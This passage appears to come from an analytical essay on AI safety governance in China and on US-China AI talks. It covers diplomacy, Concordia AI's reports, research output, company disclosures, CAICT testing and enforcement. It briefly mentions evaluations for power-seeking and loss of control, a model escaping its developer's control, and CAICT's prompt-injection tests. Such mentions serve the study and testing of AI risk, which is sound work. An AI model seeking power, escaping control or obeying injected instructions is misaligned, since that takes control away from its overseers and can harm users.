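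This is strong evidence against the idea that the two governments share values. It is weaker evidence against the narrower argument of Siddiqui and colleagues, who acknowledge that Chinese evaluations concentrate on politically sensitive content but think the two countries can still exchange tools and technical tests. For example, a Chinese standard for machine learning calls for providers to test their systems against both attackers who see only inputs and outputs and attackers who control the model's internals. Engineers can use that procedure regardless of what the model is supposed to refuse. Colville himself thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

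This reply is mostly convincing, but general-purpose tools can also be used for censorship. For example, a better method of making a model refuse reliably will also help it refuse to discuss Tiananmen. Tests of whether a model could help build a weapon are easier to share in this respect, since they measure the model's abilities rather than the opinions it expresses. But governments may want to keep good tests secret, because they may reveal what their weapons experts consider dangerous.

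### From common ground to talks

Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to find promising topics for dialogue, and they made four recommendations:

- The two governments should discuss how to test models for capabilities relevant to national security, and how to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors, including by preventing theft.
- Standards bodies should discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, but only as matters of commercial product safety.
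- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on tracing where media comes from, should involve Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them.
- Scholars and scientists should use unofficial "Track II" meetings to discuss newer ideas, such as computing thresholds and the use of AI to evaluate AI.

The recommendation on national security doesn't follow from the grades, because overlap on dangerous capabilities was only moderate. Siddiqui and colleagues admit that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where the two governments have common ground. They are probably right, since governments that already run the same tests have less to learn from each other. Counting similarities is therefore a poor guide to what the governments should discuss.

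They cite Ding's research on the Cold War to show that rivals can cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety and security to prevent unintended detonations. This is good evidence that cooperation can survive intense rivalry, but weaker evidence that overlapping rules matter, because the two superpowers both feared accidents and could act on that fear without similar laws or political systems.

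AI diplomacy so far fits that reading. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that misuse of AI or loss of control over it could cause catastrophic harm. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI, and that November the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round of talks never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025.

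Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. He had recently described "a step change in the power of one large language model", and he argued that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead.

China's commerce ministry said the first session took place within trade negotiations that September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments formally established what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called an AI dialogue. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* that the governments announced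 no easing of American export controls. Neither side agreed to slow AI development.

The US and Chinese announcements differed slightly on the timing of the next meeting. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising it "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

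Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI security risks. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The AsiaOne article doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, and whether one took place in November remains unconfirmed. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Trump spoke against global AI regulation.

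Overlap in rules probably had very little effect on the talks. They lapsed in 2025, just as Chinese guidance on severe risks was moving closer to Western concerns, and resumed in 2026, long after the American order that had supplied much of the measured overlap was gone. The change of president better explains the lapse, and fear of what criminals or terrorists could do with stronger models better explains the restart. In its analysis, Fudan University welcomes the resumption but says the two countries still take different approaches to regulation.

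Siddiqui and colleagues anticipated the agenda quite well, since their first recommendation included both non-state actors and model testing. Those topics may have been easier to agree on because each side has experts who already test models, though this is a guess.

Shared definitions will matter more if the incident channel comes into use. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Chen's ministry might regard a viral fake of a Chinese leader as a serious AI incident, while American officials would more likely think of a model that had escaped its developer's control or helped with a major cyberattack. The two governments will have to agree on which of these justifies an alert, and their existing rules differ on this.

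## What regulators and companies do: Concordia AI's reports and other records

Similar rules can lead to different behaviour, so the case also depends on what Chinese researchers, companies and officials do. Much of the English-language information on this comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. It has published four editions of its "State of AI Safety in China" report, in October 2023, May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026.

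The spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* covers technical research, diplomacy, domestic policy, company practices, and expert and public opinion. It focuses on frontier AI risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and on narrower systems with dangerous uses, such as bioengineering. Concordia took this focus from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The report leaves out military AI and most questions of data and computer security.

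This focus favours the part of *anquan* most familiar to Western readers, but Concordia openly reports what falls outside it. It found that Chinese industry associations had set up several safety projects, mostly on content and data security, and that the three biggest AI hubs had written their local policies mainly to speed up development.

Concordia also works in the field it reports on. In 2025 it co-wrote a risk management framework for frontier AI with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that features prominently in its reports. It sells advice, and it briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Concordia tries to bring Chinese and Western safety researchers together, so it has some interest in finding that they agree, though this doesn't make its figures wrong. The analysts behind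 the wider case aren't fully independent of each other. Siddiqui and colleagues used Concordia's 2023 report to find documents, and Jeffrey Ding recommended the report in his newsletter.

### Safety research

Concordia measures research by collecting papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. For the 2024 edition, it counted only papers on large models or AI for science, which kept the dataset well defined but excluded a lot of relevant work on smaller models. The figures for 2025 and 2026 below come from the 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

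| Period | Safety papers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because April 2026 could have been an unusually busy month and Concordia may have changed what it includes. But the growth is probably too large for either to explain all of it. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, gives a figure of 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, so April doesn't look like an outlier. The podcast took its numbers from Concordia's database, though, so they are not an independent check. AI research as a whole has also grown quickly, and these counts don't show whether safety's share of it has risen.

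The podcast's host estimated American and other English-speaking output at anywhere from 50 to a few hundred papers a month. That estimate is too rough to show whether China is already level, as it would be at the low end, or several times behind.

Concordia's list of key research groups is even harder to compare over time. The number fell from 13 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 because Concordia tightened its criteria to require a senior researcher who had guided at least three frontier safety papers. The 2026 edition lists 28 groups. If the requirement is still three papers, it has become easier to meet as output has grown. Concordia also uses "Chinese" broadly. Its 2024 list included Microsoft's research lab in Asia and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

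The papers' topics are better evidence of overlap than the number of papers. By spring 2024, Shanghai AI Lab had published a benchmark with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Researchers at Tianjin University were testing models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Another Shanghai benchmark tested for both harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Two years later, the Cognitive Revolution episode described Chinese papers as near one-to-one counterparts of Western ones, and speakers at an event its host attended credited American and British safety organisations as inspiration. So Chinese and Western research has converged, mostly because Chinese researchers read Western work closely.

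But most of this research happens outside the companies that release models. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about a tenth of the papers. EconoTimes also cites Nick Corvino, who wrote in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that developers treat safety more as a matter of compliance than as a research priority.

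### Promises and model tests

Chinese companies have made promises that go beyond the binding rules. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared these with the commitments American and other companies had made at the Seoul summit that May. Both groups promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety teams. Singer called this a "surprising consensus". The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the phrase but objects that the party's political goals limit what individual companies and scientists can do.

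A more practical objection is that companies can make promises without keeping them. The Seoul signatories, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.AI), had also agreed to publish safety frameworks that define which risks would be intolerable and what the company would do about them. Yet *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay written after DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, states that no leading Chinese company had published such a policy, and that DeepSeek had documented no safety testing before it let anyone download V3.2. The essay adds that Beijing already has the tools to require these policies.

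Concordia has tested models itself since 2025 through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The listing of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, gives the headline results for 2026. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. These results are compatible because the indices reflect both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, so risk can rise while safeguards improve. Part of the jump might also come from new tests, since Concordia had launched a second version of the platform only weeks before the August update.

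The stagnation on loss of control fits CAICT's medium-to-low ranking of that risk in November 2025. A report on AI agents that AI Safety in China summarised the following spring also dealt mainly with near-term problems (data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures), though it proposed limits on how much agents may do by themselves. By September 2026, however, Concordia's newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks, so the ranking may already be out of date.

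CAICT's own tests are the most regular in China, but outsiders learn little from them about any particular company. In *Abandoned?*, Ding (2025) checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT released new results every quarter, while another benchmark, SuperCLUE-Safety, had not added models since January 2024. In late 2024, CAICT tried attacks such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in a model's input, on seven language models and nine models that also handle images, but it did not say publicly which company got which score.

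The update to the tests for early 2025 was also much narrower than the first round, in April 2024, which included categories called "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT later began testing for cyber misuse, and AI Safety in China reports that CAICT found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against it. Ding notes in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT again left most models anonymous when it sorted 15 of them by level of risk in 2025. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register.

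Anonymous results probably make companies more willing to take part, and CAICT can still tell a developer privately what to fix. But customers can't use the results to choose a safer model, and a developer that does badly isn't publicly embarrassed. The authorities began work on another benchmark in July 2026, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

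### How much companies disclose

The least flattering evidence about company conduct comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California. Its researchers reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises what they found:

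- For 31 releases (3.6 percent), the company had published a safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model.
- For only nine of those 31 (1.1 percent of all releases) was the result available at or before launch.
- For 813 releases, the researchers found no safety disclosure at all.

This shows how little Chinese companies publish, but not how much they test, because they could have tested in private and the assessments they file with the state are not public. A provincial CAC office could have questioned one of the 813 models for months, though mostly about content.

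The denominator also makes the percentage look worse. The nine companies' 857 releases average about 95 each, so the total must include many small or minor versions. It also goes back to before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published safety results. Counting only each company's most capable models since 2024 would be more informative. That would probably give a higher share, but a poor result would be more worrying.

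SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies, so it gives no American figure to compare with the 3.6 percent. American developers also release minor versions without separate safety results. For their main models, though, OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish a long report of safety tests on the day of release. Google has been less reliable. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety information.

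The closest thing to a common standard for comparing companies is an index from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and has outside experts grade companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated safety frameworks, but that these "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. No Chinese company ranked in the top three of the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), but its reviewers thought that Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

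American companies disclose much more to the public about severe risks than Chinese companies do, but mostly by choice, so they could decide to disclose less. Chinese companies have more obligations to the state. Outsiders can check the American system more easily, even where it is weak.

Some Chinese developers changed their behaviour in 2026. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes Z.AI's decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages and its "billion-dollar" bet on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That autumn, Concordia's newsletter covered ByteDance's new safety department and Moonshot's efforts to curb the use of its Kimi model in cyberattacks.

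DeepSeek went further and paid for an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms for a commissioned study, though a small organisation may still want repeat business. The report came out on 26 November. If "0813" is a date, as such labels usually are, that was more than three months after that version of the model. These cases came too late to make much difference to SemiAnalysis's count, and repeating the count in 2027 would show whether they were exceptions.

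### Enforcement and Zhang's critique

The CAC's enforcement is hard to measure because it can block a product simply by withholding a filing number. It does publicise its campaigns, and in June 2025 it announced that the first phase of a drive against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Such totals don't show whether any large company had to change what it did. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest, provides some evidence of action against a large company. It lists CAC penalties for labelling violations by CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, all ByteDance products.

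The police also inspect AI companies. On 6 December the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security said that more than 60 percent of the companies inspected in 2026 had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, reports that more than 200 services had also failed to implement the required cybersecurity protections, and that some models leaked personal information or internal credentials. The bureau didn't say how many companies it had inspected, named none of them and announced no penalties.

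According to the bureau, most operators had spent their security budgets on filtering their models' output and had left the handling of data largely unchecked. This would make sense if companies prepare for the test they know they will face. By 31 October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the CAC's filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, but the bureau warned that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is secure. It also said a company building a public service on someone else's model must pass its own security assessment. This sounds stricter than the Guangzhou guide, which requires no assessment report in such cases. Either the rules are tightening or two parts of the state interpret them differently.

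Angela Huyue Zhang has made the best-known argument that China's rules are softer than they look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argued that foreign commentators had focused on the rules' restrictive wording and missed their signal to industry. On her account, the 2023 measures and various local AI laws offer the public little protection. They mainly serve to signal state support for AI to companies and investors, and to help coordinate the people needed to build it. She called the approach strategically lenient and warned that, while it gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage, it could lead to accidents later.

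If Zhang is right, strict rules don't necessarily mean strict control. But her argument does little to weaken the case that the rules are sophisticated, since knowing when to hold back is a sign of sophistication. Much of the leniency is also stated openly. Article 3 of the 2023 measures commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and the CAC softened both the generative AI draft and the companion rules where companies would have struggled to comply.

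The state has been strict about political content but lenient about much of the rest. This makes Zhang and Sheehan easier to reconcile than they first appear, because she writes mostly about protection for the public and he writes mostly about what a company must do to launch a chatbot.

A deliberate balance could explain why the police announced no fines, but it is a worse explanation for widespread problems with training data more than three years after the CAC required companies to obtain it lawfully. It seems more likely that officials had rarely checked whether companies complied. Leniency that depends on official discretion can also end suddenly, and companies that have learned to neglect a rule may then find it enforced. In her book *High Wire* (2024), Zhang describes Chinese regulation of technology companies as swinging from laxity to crackdown and back.

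### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, China also launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, called the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, so it brings together many of the experts whose views on severe risks resemble those of Western researchers. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment that June, Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest described the launch as part of a wider change in which China was talking more concretely about catastrophic risks while also pushing harder to spread AI through its economy.

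The association's clearest role so far has been to represent China abroad and host foreigners at home. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that the association organised the conference's first plenary on AI safety. There, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The conference also produced a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia found it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

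Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, were impressed by the association's members but saw obstacles to turning their ambition into influence. Britain's institute has its own staff and budget and tests leading models, sometimes before release. The Chinese association is a coalition whose members have other jobs, and it has no comparable role in testing. Individual members may still have considerable influence. CAICT, for example, advises on rules and tests models itself. But the association cannot keep an unsafe model off the market. The CAC can, though it has mostly used that power to control content.
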